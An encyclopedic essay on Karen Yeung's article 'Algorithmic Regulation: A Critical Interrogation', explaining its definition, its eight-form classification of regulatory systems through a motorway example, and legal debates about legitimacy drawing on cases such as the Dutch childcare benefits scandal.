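# Karen Yeung's "Algorithmic Regulation: A Critical Interrogation" and its classification of systems

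## The article and its definition of algorithmic regulation

Algorithmic regulation is regulation by decision-making systems that continually use computation to generate knowledge from data collected in the regulated setting. Regulation here means an intentional attempt by a state or private body to manage risk or change behaviour to reach a goal set in advance. Examples include an app that scores drivers and drops the low scorers, and an email filter that learns to catch spam. Researchers commonly take the concept from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who defined it in "Algorithmic Regulation: A Critical Interrogation", published in *Regulation & Governance* in 2018.

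Yeung submitted the manuscript in August 2016. The journal published it online in July 2017 and in print in December 2018, so other scholars cite the same nineteen-page article as either "Yeung 2017" or "Yeung 2018". When she wrote it, Yeung directed a centre for technology and law at King's College London; in January 2018 she moved to a post spanning law and computer science at the University of Birmingham. The article is a conceptual study with no new data. Yeung draws on studies of regulation, law, surveillance and data to define algorithmic regulation, sort it into eight forms and survey doubts about its legitimacy. She returned to the concept with the social scientist Lena Ulbricht in *Algorithmic regulation*, the introduction to a special issue on the subject. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) call the original article a "skeleton" that needs flesh from other disciplines, and they acknowledge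 its gaps.

### Where the idea came from

The article's definition of "regulation" comes from Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics. In *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*, a lecture on failures such as the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the Pike River mine explosion, Black (2014) defined regulation as an organised effort to control risks or people's conduct for a "publicly stated objective". The regulator need not be a state, but the effort must have a purpose, so prices or customs that steer people without anyone intending it are not regulation.

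Ulbricht and Yeung add that regulation in Black's sense has three functions: setting a standard, gathering information, and acting to bring behaviour into line. Together these make up a cybernetic process, or control loop. For example, a speed limit sets the standard, a camera identifies who is speeding, and a fine deters them. Without the camera or the fine, the loop would be incomplete.

Yeung changed one detail of Black's definition, replacing a "publicly stated" objective with a "pre-specified" one. A company that keeps its aims private is arguably not regulating anybody under Black's wording, but it is under Yeung's if it fixed those aims beforehand. The change matters because people apply the concept to private platforms.

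The phrase "algorithmic regulation" was in use in Silicon Valley before Yeung's article. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher and investor, promoted it as a better way to govern in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, the closing chapter of Code for America's *Beyond Transparency* (2013). He argued that governments concentrate on rules and seldom check whether the rules achieve anything. He thought they should write broad goals into law and constantly revise the detailed regulations, as programmers revise code. He listed four features of a successful system: a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether that outcome is being achieved, algorithms that adjust to new data, and a periodic deeper check on the algorithms themselves. In his view, credit-card fraud detection and spam filters already worked this way, and central banks came closest among public bodies.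 He also admired Uber, which has passengers rate drivers and drops those with poor ratings.

O'Reilly did warn that data collected for one purpose tend to be used for others, and that tracking a car's speed also means tracking its location. He proposed strict limits on reuse and data that outsiders could audit.

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov replied to O'Reilly in the *Guardian* with *The rise of data and the death of politics* (2014). In an excerpt republished by the P2P Foundation, Morozov granted that everybody wants health, education and security, but argued that people disagree about how to provide them and that the choice of means often shapes the result. O'Reilly asked whether a system works, but Morozov also wanted to know who benefits. Italy's income meter compares what people spend with what they declare, yet such tools do nothing about families rich enough to move money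 offshore or get exemptions written into law. Morozov called O'Reilly's vision "politics without politics", in which conflict looks like a shortage of data. O'Reilly's safeguards do not meet this objection, because an audit can establish that a system is reaching its goal, but not that the goal was good or that the right people chose it.

Yeung takes neither side in her definition. It covers O'Reilly's goal, measurement and adjustment but not his periodic check on the algorithms, because he was describing a successful system and she was describing any system of the kind, including bad ones.

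Medina's *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015) presents Project Cybersyn as a historical form of algorithmic regulation. Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile built this computer network under the British cybernetician Stafford Beer as part of its nationalisation programme, until the military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the work. In a *New Yorker* essay quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, Morozov found the same cybernetic principle in Beer's network and O'Reilly's proposal, despite their very different politics.

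### The definition as a test

In the article's abstract Yeung packs the definition into a single sentence of nearly seventy words. Taken apart, it yields five questions to put to a system:

1. Is there a goal set in advance?
2. Does the system continually collect data from the setting it regulates?
3. Does it generate knowledge from those data by computation?
4. Does it make a decision, or recommend one?
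5. Does it refine its operations, or prompt somebody to refine them?

The goal must be set before the system operates, and it must be to manage risk or alter behaviour. This excludes unintended effects, such as drivers crowding a side street because their navigation apps all happen to favour it. Yeung's definition does not limit the regulator to the state, although some later writers, including the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, use the term more narrowly.

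Yeung's definition requires data to arrive "in real time on a continuous basis", directly from "numerous dynamic components" of the regulated setting. Phones, vehicles and payment terminals would be obvious sources. An inspector's annual visit would not qualify, nor would a census, however advanced the software that analyses it.

The phrase "continual computational generation of knowledge" does not require the computation to be sophisticated. It covers a machine-learning model that makes forecasts, and probably also a program that detects speeding by comparing a driver's measured speed with the limit.

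Yeung defines algorithmic regulation in terms of decision-making systems, but the classification in the same abstract includes both systems that carry out a response automatically and recommender systems, which advise a person who then decides. A system can therefore fall within the definition even if a human makes the final decision.

The refinement clause is the hardest to apply. The system must "automatically refine (or prompt refinement of)" its operations "if necessary", so a person may do the refining, and a system that has not yet needed correction can still qualify. It is less clear what must be refined. It cannot be only the behavioural standard, because Yeung's eight forms include systems with fixed standards. The most plausible reading is that refinement includes any correction that keeps the setting on course for the goal, such as changing a threshold, adding a routing rule or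 removing a driver from a platform.

Yeung kept the long definition almost unchanged in *Algorithmic Regulation*, the 2019 book she edited with the political scientist Martin Lodge, as quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2021). But Ulbricht and Yeung also give a much shorter definition, in which algorithmic regulation is a sustained, intentional attempt to use algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk. This version doesn't require continuous data or refinement. A tax office that runs a scoring program over the year's returns every spring and audits the highest scorers would meet the short definition but not the long one, because its data come once a year. Two researchers who agree on all the facts about that office could still disagree about whether it counts as algorithmic regulation, so it helps to state which definition is in use. The five questions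 follow the long one.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Uber's driver app is a clear case of algorithmic regulation. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Control and coordination through algorithms* summarises a study by Florian Eyert, Florian Irgmaier and Lena Ulbricht, who used an extended version of Yeung's concept to examine how the app influences drivers. The company sets the goal, drivers' phones and passengers' ratings supply the data, and the software computes a result and acts on it. As Ulbricht and Yeung retell the study, Uber stresses its drivers' autonomy, yet the app measures compliance so closely, and the threat of exclusion is so constant, that disobedience is almost impossible in practice. If removing a low-rated driver counts as a correction toward the goal, the app also meets the definition's refinement condition.

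A self-adjusting spam filter passes all five questions just as easily. The concept is broad because it covers any system with a certain kind of mechanism, however little that mechanism matters to anyone.

The central bank, O'Reilly's favourite public example, fits Yeung's definition less well. It has a clear goal and changes course when it misses, but it relies heavily on periodic statistics, which a committee deliberates over. On Yeung's wording it fails at least the data question, so her concept is narrower than O'Reilly's.

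The most instructive exclusions are two United Nations platforms, Haze Gazer and CycloMon. Pulse Lab Jakarta, a UN data laboratory in Indonesia, built Haze Gazer to track smoke from forest and land fires. According to PreventionWeb's *Scaling up haze gazer*, Haze Gazer combines satellite data on fire hotspots with social signals to show where the fires are, how strong they are and how affected people are responding. Pulse Lab Jakarta (2019) reported that the platform had a place in the Situation Room of the Indonesian president's office and had informed the design of CycloMon, a cyclone monitor for South Pacific countries.

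Haze Gazer fits the definition well on the first three questions. UN Global Pulse's *Stories of Change* (2018) describes it as a tool to "track and manage the impact of fire and haze events", so its goal is to manage risk. It receives data continually and uses computation to turn them into a picture of the crisis. But it neither carries out a response nor recommends one, so Ulbricht and Yeung place both platforms outside Yeung's original conception and suggest calling them "algorithmic surveillance".

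In *Data jurisdictions and rival regimes of algorithmic regulation*, the legal scholars Johns and Compton (2022) describe three "domains of algorithmic regulation" that meet in the platforms Haze Gazer and CycloMon. The first is the market, which supplies data from Twitter and other social media. The second is public science, which supplies data from NASA and the US weather and ocean agency. The third is humanitarian work, which the platforms serve. Each domain has its own norms about what data are for and who may use them. Johns and Compton argue that users looking at a finished map can hardly see where these norms conflict. Some contentious norms then spread simply because people use the map every day.

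Ulbricht and Yeung accept much of this. Someone has to choose the inputs, merge them and decide how the result should look, and those choices shape what officials believe is happening. Yeung's concept covers only decisions, so it leaves out the influence that the platforms have without making any.

Yeung, who wrote the original article, concedes with Ulbricht that it never spelled out "what, precisely, constitutes a 'decision'". This makes it hard to classify security programmes that flag travellers as suspicious. Officers use a flag to decide whom to examine more closely, so it looks like a recommendation. But the extra scrutiny is unwelcome and frightening for the traveller, and can amount to a sanction. It is also doubtful whether these programmes have a goal specified in advance, because "security" can be too vague and changeable to count as one.

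Ulbricht and Yeung's remarks suggest a working rule, which is that a system counts if its designers built it to inform or automate a particular kind of decision. A flag meant to settle who faces closer examination counts under this rule, but a map of smoke does not. The rule is usable, though a small addition can change how a system is classified. If Pulse Lab Jakarta added a ranked list of villages to evacuate first, Haze Gazer would become a recommender system, even though its data and nearly all its computation would stay the same. Anyone studying how software shapes what governments notice would therefore be unwise to exclude a system merely because it lacks such a list.

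### Regulation or governance, by algorithms or of them

Many researchers use "algorithmic governance" to mean much the same thing, and Ulbricht and Yeung see no clear-cut difference in how the two terms are used. They keep "regulation" for two reasons. First, it is faithful to Yeung's article, which follows Black in treating regulation as the part of governance that pursues a purpose someone has set. Second, they think "governance" fits algorithmic systems less well. That word came to describe a change in government that David Osborne and Ted Gaebler called moving from "rowing", or providing services, to "steering" others who provide them. Ulbricht and Yeung say algorithmic systems row, because those who run them often impose rules unilaterally instead of negotiating them.

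The appeal to Black is the better reason, because the restriction to intended purposes narrows the definition, while "rowing" did not quite mean imposing rules on people. Ulbricht and Yeung are not strict about terminology in any case. Several contributors to their special issue write "governance", so a study with that word in its title may well concern systems that pass all five questions.

The term "algorithmic regulation" is also ambiguous because it can mean regulation by algorithms, which uses algorithms to control behaviour, or regulation of algorithms, which controls the algorithms themselves. Uber's app is an example of the first. The European Union's AI Act, which was a proposal when Ulbricht and Yeung were writing and has since become law, is an example of the second. Yeung's article is primarily about regulation by algorithms, though her doubts about its legitimacy lead toward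 the question of how to control it. Ulbricht and Yeung consider the double meaning productive and use the term for both. However, it complicates classification, because Yeung's eight forms are types of decision-making system, which do not include statutes such as the AI Act.

### Whether any of it is new

Control systems set standards, gathered information and modified behaviour long before computers. Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken, of the London School of Economics, therefore asked what, if anything, sets algorithmic regulation apart. Their chapter opens *Algorithmic Regulation* (2017), a collection of workshop papers by Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues. They considered five possible differences. The first is that algorithms can "learn" and their code is far from transparent. The second is their vast computing power, and the third is their capacity to store enough data to allow new comparisons.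 The fourth is that detection is insidious, since users casually accept terms of service and lose control over their profiles. The fifth is that algorithmic regulation changes behaviour through nudges and the design of the user's surroundings.

Lodge and Mennicken tentatively suggest that algorithmic regulation is only partly new. In storage and processing, it extends what already existed. It differs in kind where the algorithm does much of its own updating, out of outsiders' sight, and it is distinctive in relying on observation and default settings. However, they distrust simple claims that machines learn. An algorithm's initial settings and the available information both shape what it does, so no algorithm is neutral, and even the people who set one up may not be able to see how it learns. They conclude that using algorithms to regulate calls for regulating the algorithms themselves, to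 deal with the biases built into them.

Two years later, Lodge and Mennicken (2019) argued in *Reflecting on public service regulation by algorithm* that the widespread enthusiasm for algorithmic regulation hides much deeper disagreements about how to regulate at all. O'Reilly and Morozov had already shown this.

Yeung's definition allows staff to do the refining and the standard to stay fixed, and it does not require nudges or a machine that rewrites its own rules. A system can therefore be algorithmic regulation in Yeung's sense even if it has none of the features that Lodge and Mennicken regard as different in kind from older forms of control.

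## How to classify a system among the eight forms

Yeung classifies systems that meet the definition using three choices, one for each stage of the control loop. Yeung lists the two options for each choice in the article's abstract.

A system's standard is either fixed or adaptive. A fixed standard stays as somebody set it, while the system itself adjusts an adaptive standard as it pursues its goal. The goal stays the same in both cases. On a motorway, for example, the goal might be fewer deaths and the standard a speed limit, which an adaptive system could vary without changing the goal.

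The system gathers information using either historic data or "predictions based on inferred data". This wording is a little misleading because predictions also come from historic data. Orrù (2022) gives Yeung's fuller explanation in *The European PNR Directive as an instance of pre-emptive, risk-based algorithmic security*, a study of how European states screen air passengers. Reactive systems analyse historical data, whereas pre-emptive systems use it to infer how people will behave in future. The difference is therefore whether the system responds to a record of something that happened or to a forecast.

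When the system acts on behaviour, it either carries out the response automatically or recommends one to a person who decides.

Two options at each of three stages give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 forms. The broader split between reactive and pre-emptive systems is the same as the choice between records and predictions, so it adds no further forms. The four forms that use records are reactive, and the four that use predictions are pre-emptive.

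A common summary of the scheme keeps only two distinctions, for example whether a system is reactive or pre-emptive and whether it is automatic or advisory, which gives four forms instead of eight. Keeping only those two puts a road with a permanent 70 mph limit in the same category as one whose limit changes by the minute.

### Eight versions of motorway speed control

In an example that is not Yeung's, a motorway authority wants to reduce deaths. Sensors measure every vehicle's speed continuously, and software processes the measurements. The speed limit is either a fixed 70 mph or one that the system varies with the weather and traffic. The system responds either to an offence it has recorded or to one it predicts, and it either imposes a penalty itself or advises a police officer. Because nobody has yet committed a predicted offence, the automatic penalty for one is a temporary cap on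 the vehicle's speed rather than a fine.

| Standard | Information | Response | Motorway illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Historic data (reactive) | Automatic | The system records a car at 82 mph and fines the driver. |
| Fixed | Historic data (reactive) | Recommendation | The system records a car at 82 mph and advises an officer to fine the driver. |
| Fixed | Prediction (pre-emptive) | Automatic | The system predicts that a driver will exceed 70 mph and caps the car's speed. |
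| Fixed | Prediction (pre-emptive) | Recommendation | The system predicts that a driver will exceed 70 mph and advises an officer to stop the car. |
| Adaptive | Historic data (reactive) | Automatic | The system lowers the limit to 50 mph in heavy rain, records a car at 60 mph and fines the driver. |
| Adaptive | Historic data (reactive) | Recommendation | The system lowers the limit to 50 mph, records a car at 60 mph and advises an officer to fine the driver. |
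| Adaptive | Prediction (pre-emptive) | Automatic | The system lowers the limit to 50 mph, predicts that a driver will not slow down and caps the car's speed. |
| Adaptive | Prediction (pre-emptive) | Recommendation | The system lowers the limit to 50 mph, predicts that a driver will not slow down and advises an officer to stop the car. |

The forms differ in what has to be true for the response to be correct. If the speed limit is fixed and the system responds to a recorded offence, only the speed measurement has to be right. If the limit varies, somebody also has to establish what it was when the car passed. If the system acts on a prediction, there is no offence to check, and capping the car's speed makes it impossible to find out whether the driver would have sped.

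### What evidence settles each choice

To find out whether a standard is fixed or adaptive, a researcher needs its value on several dates and a record of who or what changed it. If software lowered a speed limit from 70 to 50 mph, the standard is adaptive. If a minister raises the limit to 80 mph, the standard is still fixed in Yeung's sense, because the system did not change it. Classification is harder when software proposes changes and staff approve them, but if staff approve every proposal without looking at it, the standard is adaptive in practice.

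The file behind an individual response usually shows whether the system is reactive or pre-emptive. It contains an event with a time and a place if the system is reactive, and a score or a probability if it is pre-emptive. Whether the system uses machine learning does not determine which type it is. For example, a neural network that reads number plates only records which cars went past.

Systems that look for hidden offences are harder to classify. Yeung (2022), in *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration*, describes one that the Dutch tax authorities began using in 2013. It built risk profiles of child benefit recipients to identify suspected fraud. The fraud may already have happened, so the profile is not strictly a forecast, but it does not record an offence either. The phrase "predictions based on inferred data" is broad enough to include such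 a profile, but the explanation that Orrù reports covers only future behaviour. It seems best to classify these systems as pre-emptive, because people face a response based on a statistical inference about them, and to note that the inference may concern the past.

To tell automatic execution from recommendation, a researcher can ask what happens if nobody intervenes. If a fine goes out unless an officer stops it, execution is automatic. If nothing happens until an officer acts, the system is a recommender, at least formally. To find out whether the officer really decides, the researcher would want to know how long officers spend on each case, what they can see besides the recommendation, and how often they reject it. A low rejection rate is weak evidence that officers simply defer to the system, since its recommendations may be good. The evidence is stronger if officers accept nearly everything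 and later checks find many mistakes.

The Dutch benefits system shows why an official description is weak evidence of a system's form. The authorities adopted it to help identify fraud early, which sounds like a recommender. In Yeung's account, they ran it without meaningful human oversight, and its internal workings were hidden. Parents who made minor administrative errors in good faith were accused of fraud and told to repay every benefit payment they had received. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families. In practice, the system was much closer to automatic execution than its stated purpose suggests.

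### Whether a fixed standard leaves anything to refine

At first sight, four of the eight forms don't fit Yeung's definition of algorithmic regulation. They have a fixed standard, but the definition requires a system to refine its operations, or prompt somebody to refine them, when necessary.

Systems that enforce a fixed rule, such as a permanent 70 mph limit, would have trouble fitting O'Reilly's version of algorithmic regulation. He wanted to keep the outcome and revise the rules, and he objected to rules that never change. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), an article on how society might oversee the algorithms that govern it, quotes and endorses his version.

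Yeung's wording is broader, because it requires the system to refine its "operations". The motorway authority can serve its goal while keeping the limit at 70 mph by moving cameras to dangerous stretches, correcting faulty sensors, retraining the model that predicts offences or sending patrols out at different hours. All four fixed-standard forms can therefore meet the definition, provided that somebody or something checks whether the goal is being met. Cameras that fine everyone above 70 mph match the table's description of a fixed, reactive and automatic system, but they fail the definition if neither the software nor the staff ever check whether deaths are falling. The definition requires refinement only "if necessary", but this can hardly exempt a system that could never detect the need for it.

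The line between operations and standards is also less firm than this answer implies. Suppose the legal limit stays at 70 mph, but the system fines only drivers above 77 mph and lowers that threshold to 73 mph after a bad month. Officially, only enforcement has changed, but regular drivers who learn where the fines begin face a new standard. A researcher should therefore record both the official standard and the level at which the system responds, and treat the standard as adaptive if the system changes that level.

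*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) separates several of these adjustments in a model of firms that respond strategically to rules that computers can apply. Regulators can move thresholds, change how intensively they audit, randomise their enforcement margins, or add safeguards based on outcomes. Moving a threshold changes the standard, while more intensive auditing changes only the operations. In the model, ordinary adaptive regulation reduced harm to consumers only slightly, from 0.202 to 0.194, and had little or no stable effect on how closely firms clustered at the legal boundary. A design aimed at gaming reduced harm by 0.025 and clustering by 0.032. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how firms behave, but they are a reason not to read "adaptive" as praise, since a system can keep adjusting its standard and achieve little.

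### Where real systems do not fit

Security programmes are hard to classify at every stage. *The algorithmic regulation of security* (Bellanova and de Goede, 2022) examines two transatlantic programmes that turn commercial data into material for security agencies. The first uses Passenger Name Records, which airlines collect at booking and check-in. The second, the Terrorism Financing Tracking Program, uses data from SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. The paper focuses on the programmes' infrastructure, including how it structures data, what its architecture allows and what its interfaces show users.

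Their study is the basis for Ulbricht and Yeung's doubt that security programmes have a goal set in advance. Without such a goal, there is nothing to classify. Orrù, however, accepts that the European Union's 2016 passenger-record directive has a goal, though a vague one, and treats the system as algorithmic regulation. The directive limits the use of the data to preventing, detecting, investigating and prosecuting terrorism and serious crime. Orrù's view seems reasonable, because a written purpose that rules out some uses is enough to count as a goal. It would be less convincing if officials could add new purposes as they went along.

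Bellanova and de Goede also highlight "emergent modes of standard setting", which they present as enriching Yeung's taxonomy. Under the European directive, for example, national police units score every passenger against secret risk criteria, which they may change at any time in response to the data they process. Orrù imagines a passenger who buys a ticket shortly before the flight, pays in cash and checks in 30 kg of luggage for a three-day round trip. All of this is legal, but the combination might lead officials to select the passenger for closer examination. Paying in cash is a useful warning sign only on routes where most people pay by other means, so what counts as suspicious depends on what other passengers do.

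This standard is hard to classify as fixed or adaptive because the laws against terrorism stay the same while the criteria for suspicion change. The criteria are the better basis for classification because they trigger the response, so the standard is not fixed. Whether it is adaptive in Yeung's sense depends on whether the system or its staff change the criteria. When Orrù wrote, it was unclear whether software generated any of them.

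A more basic problem is that Yeung's choice between fixed and adaptive standards seems to assume a standard that people are supposed to meet, such as a speed limit. Passengers have no such standard here, because they cannot obey a secret profile. The argument for secrecy is that terrorists would change their behaviour if they knew the criteria, so the system works best when nobody adjusts to it.

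The European system also uses both kinds of information. It checks passengers against police databases, which is reactive, and estimates the risk of future crimes, which is pre-emptive. Classifying the database check and the risk score separately makes more sense, because any one of the eight forms would describe only one of them.

Bellanova and de Goede found the response hardest to fit into Yeung's two options, and they place the "risk flag" between a recommendation and an automatic sanction. A researcher can remove some of this difficulty by specifying which decision the flag affects. Officials first decide whether to examine a traveller more closely, and later what to do about anything they find. Under the European directive, staff must manually check a high score before they select the traveller, so the flag is a recommendation for both decisions.

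In New Zealand's visa system, software assigns each applicant a risk level, according to *An eye for an ‘I’*, a critical assessment of AI tools in migration and asylum management. This level guides how much verification an immigration officer must carry out, but it has no direct relationship with the final visa decision. The system therefore comes close to automatic execution in setting the checks, but it doesn't recommend whether to grant the visa.

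Even after the decision is specified, whether the extra scrutiny is itself a sanction depends on how much it burdens the traveller. This classification affects what due process the traveller can expect.

### Whether a recommendation is the milder option

Shortly before writing the article on algorithmic regulation, Yeung gave reasons to doubt that being able to refuse a recommendation makes it milder than automatic execution. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2017) separates automated decisions from "decision-guidance", in which software steers a person who makes the final choice. The argument starts from the nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's name for a way of arranging choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives, such as putting salad in front of the lasagne in a cafeteria.

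Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either one, though taking a hump at speed is uncomfortable and may damage the car. The hump is crude because it slows down ambulances along with everyone else. Google Maps keeps recalculating the route using live data on the car's position and on predicted congestion, and it makes a new suggestion if the driver ignores one. Yeung calls this kind of continuously updated, personalised guidance a "hypernudge". It adjusts to the individual's behaviour and to trends across the whole population, and it returns data to the company, which can use them for other purposes.

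In the eight-part scheme, Google Maps would be an adaptive, pre-emptive recommender, although Yeung does not make this classification in *‘Hypernudge’*. The third choice, between automatic enforcement and recommendation, is difficult here. Yeung writes in that article that such techniques allow "automatic enforcement to take place dynamically", which sounds like the opposite of a recommendation. Both descriptions are defensible, because the software automatically changes what appears on the driver's screen but only recommends where the car should go.

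Yeung gives several reasons why this soft form of power can be strong. Most people visit only sites on the first page or two of internet search results, though they could in theory look through them all, so the ranking largely determines what they read. A single hypernudge by Facebook can also affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time. In *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, Danaher (2017) compares hypernudging with pension plans that enrol workers unless they opt out. The workers can technically opt out, but the designers hope they won't. An ordinary nudge like this changes slowly, after people have reviewed it, while an algorithmic one keeps learning from the individual and from everyone else.

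A recommendation is not always as harsh as a penalty. A driver who ignores Google Maps may lose a few minutes but does not have to pay or appeal a fine. There is also evidence that people resist guidance. Ulbricht and Yeung describe a study by Noemi Festic in which internet users did not follow algorithmic recommendations blindly, though only a few were aware of the risks and had ways of coping with them. The hypernudge argument is strongest where people do not notice the guidance or have no practical alternative, and weaker where they can easily compare it with something else.

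It also matters who receives the recommendation. A driver can ignore advice from Google Maps, but in the motorway example the advice goes to a police officer, and the driver has no say in whether the officer follows it. Yeung counts both as decision-guidance, since the article's examples include predictive policing, which helps officials choose whom to inspect. Yet only the person who receives the advice can refuse it. In the Dutch benefits case, that was the tax authorities, not the parents.

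## How to judge whether a system is legitimate

Two systems can take the same form in Yeung's scheme even if only one is legitimate. A system is legitimate if those who exercise power have adequate justification for it and answer for it to the people affected. Yeung's article draws its doubts about legitimacy from existing research. Its stated aim, quoted by Ulbricht and Yeung, was to "identify what is at stake in the rise of algorithmic power".

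The article therefore mainly surveyed other people's debates. Yeung set out more specific doubts of her own in a 2022 lecture on the "new public analytics", her name for the spread of automated and data-driven decision-making through public administration since about 2010. Other arguments come from later work, chiefly by Mireille Hildebrandt, Emre Bayamlıoğlu, Reuben Binns and Nathalie Smuha.

Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, uses "algorithmic regulation" more narrowly than Yeung does, to mean public authorities' use of algorithmic systems to inform or take administrative acts, such as granting a benefit. This definition excludes Uber's app but includes a program that checks benefit claims once a year. Restricting the term to public bodies makes sense because, as Yeung argues, unhappy customers can leave a firm that has competitors, but citizens cannot choose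 another tax office.

### The case for such systems

Supporters of these systems point mainly to consistency, speed and cost. Officials in different offices interpret the same rule differently, and a few are corrupt. Software applies the same interpretation to everyone, and Smuha grants that in theory this could keep officials closer to the law. Automation also appeals to public bodies with shrinking budgets, because it can handle far more cases than their staff.

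These benefits are plausible but not guaranteed. Poland introduced a system that profiled unemployed people, partly to end differences between local job centres. Panoptykon, a Polish campaign group, found that the share of people in each profile still varied strongly between offices, in part because officials explained the questions differently. Yeung similarly argues that even a Covid contact-tracing app that alerted every contact without error would not reduce infections unless those people stayed at home.

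The critics' evidence has limits too. Smuha deliberately chose cases in which systems threaten the rule of law, and says they do not show that every system does so. The cases are good evidence of how systems go wrong, but not of how often this happens.

The three stages of Yeung's control loop offer a convenient order for questioning a system, though the questions below are not Yeung's own list.

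### Who chose the goal and the standard?

A firm mostly pursues profit, which is easy to quantify. A public body has several disputed goals, so somebody must decide what its software should optimise. Yeung argues that this decision often falls to technical developers, who may not realise that it is political. Even a deliberate choice can be hard for outsiders to see. For example, the "personalised" service promised under Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, sounds like a gain for claimants. Richard Pope, a founding member of the government's digital service, wrote that it was more about letting the government "personalise the demands placed on the public".

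*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* gives two reasons why a law passed by parliament is not enough to make a system legitimate. Legislators cannot anticipate all the ways a system might evolve, and having to account for a particular system forces its operator to state its goals in full.

Turning a law into code also changes the standard it sets. In Smuha's example, Belgian law lets migrants apply for a residence permit from inside the country in "exceptional circumstances". Legislators left the phrase open to cover events they could not foresee. A program would need a list of circumstances, or data that stand in for them, and whoever wrote the list would be narrowing the law.

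Sometimes nobody chose the standard. Idaho used a statistical tool to set care budgets for disabled adults. Needing help with feeding lowered a person's budget by $5,715, and having certain additional neurological impairments lowered it by $8,095. A flaw in the model caused these perverse results, and it came to light only after people whose budgets had fallen brought a class action.

Adaptive standards make it especially hard to maintain legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know the rules and plan around them. If software keeps adjusting a standard, a person who complied yesterday may break it today by doing the same thing. Yeung sees the same danger in "agile" development, in which programmers revise software in short cycles and so make policy as they go. Giving people notice can solve much of this problem. A motorway limit that changes by the minute is fair enough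 if drivers can read it on a sign, but a secret enforcement threshold is unfair even if it changes only once a year.

Fixed standards do not guarantee certainty either. Universal Credit recalculated payments every month without allowing for how often employers paid their staff, so it overestimated some people's earnings in one month and underestimated them in another. The formula stayed the same, but claimants could not predict their income, and some turned to food banks. Smuha also warns of the opposite fault, where code still applies an old reading of the law after circumstances have changed.

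### What does the system infer, and about whom?

Prediction is in tension with the idea that people answer for their own acts. Smuha argues that people's rights and duties should depend on their own conduct or situation, not on how much they resemble other people. For example, an ill person's care should depend on what that person needs rather than on the needs of patients an algorithm groups with them.

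*The 'rule of law' implications of data-driven decision-making* (2018) links this problem to public bodies' increasing tendency to derive the rules for automated decisions from data instead of consciously designing them. The article argues that this shift threatens, among other things, law's concern with causes. For instance, if people who frequently move house commit more benefit fraud, that correlation gives no reason to think that a particular tenant has done anything wrong.

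Human officials also generalise from past cases, so generalisation alone is not grounds for objection. The objection is stronger when a prediction leads directly to a serious consequence for an individual. The Berlin police use a system called KrimPro to predict which areas face a high risk of burglary and to decide where to send officers. An extra patrol takes nothing away from any resident. Stopping someone's benefit because of a risk score is much harder to justify, because the claimant then has to prove that their case is unlike the past cases behind the score.

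Legitimacy also depends on where the data came from. German accommodation centres used a database called QMM to organise shelter, food and medical care for refugees. According to Yeung, immigration authorities secretly used it to find people for deportation, since swipe-card data showed when residents had come back. The refugees had no practical way to refuse, because they needed the cards to get in.

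### Can the person affected get reasons, a hearing and a remedy?

Automatic execution limits officials' discretion to depart from the usual response when a case calls for it. Indiana began automating eligibility checks for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans, under a plan launched in 2006. The system treated any departure from the application process, even a missed phone call, as a refusal to cooperate, and denied the claim. A caseworker might have called again. Smuha argues that automation moves discretion from officials to programmers, who exercise it before they know anything about the individual case.

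Smuha calls the resulting danger "algorithmic rule by law". Under rule by law, the government applies rules without discretion or nuance, even where the result is unjust, whereas under the rule of law, legal rules also bind the government and leave room for judgment. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits this description, but it also shows that software is only part of the problem. The tax authorities themselves had read the law as "all or nothing", so a parent who could not prove some of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. The algorithm let them apply that reading to many more families.

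Putting officials back in charge is therefore only a partial answer. Ulbricht and Yeung summarise Binns's argument about individual justice, the ideal that an official must decide each case on its own merits. This ideal is in tension with consistency, because treating like cases alike means comparing them. Binns concludes that machines may deliver consistency but cannot protect individual justice by themselves, and that adding a human does not guarantee it.

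Two of Smuha's cases support Binns on the last point. A Berlin police officer told researchers that following KrimPro's prediction carried no personal risk, even when it seemed stupid, because a bad result "will not be my responsibility". In Poland, officials had to record why an unemployed person found it hard to take up work, but the software's list of reasons did not include homelessness. One counsellor would have entered "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills instead. Both officials were in the loop, but the police officer had little incentive to disagree with the system, and the counsellor could not record homelessness as the reason.

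Bayamlıoğlu starts from the person's right to contest a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, gives people this right against solely automated decisions. Lawyers had long argued over whether the regulation also contains a right to an explanation. Ulbricht and Yeung report that Bayamlıoğlu avoids that dispute by asking what a person would need to challenge a decision. These needs include notice, access to information, a system that people can interpret, and institutions that oversee it. The test is useful because it shows when an explanation is inadequate. For example, a list of general risk factors is of little help to someone who needs to show that one figure in their file is wrong. However, the word "solely" weakens Article 22, since an authority may claim that an official made the decision when the official merely approved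 it.

Hildebrandt, a legal philosopher, wants the challenge to begin earlier. *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018) distinguishes law from regulation and asks whether machine-learning tools for legal prediction and argument should count as law or as regulation. Law does more than regulate in Yeung's sense. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), Hildebrandt points out that legal acts create things, as when accepting an offer creates a binding contract, and that the ambiguity of natural language leaves people room to resist how others define them. A system could therefore change behaviour very effectively and still lack the features that make law a protection.

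Hildebrandt's remedy is "agonistic machine learning", from the Greek word for a contest. Developers, lawyers and the people subject to a system's decisions would have to challenge its design as opponents challenge each other's case in court. For example, they would dispute which data it learns from and what its measure of accuracy leaves out. Hildebrandt does not reject machine learning, and argues that the people affected should learn how it works and help design it.

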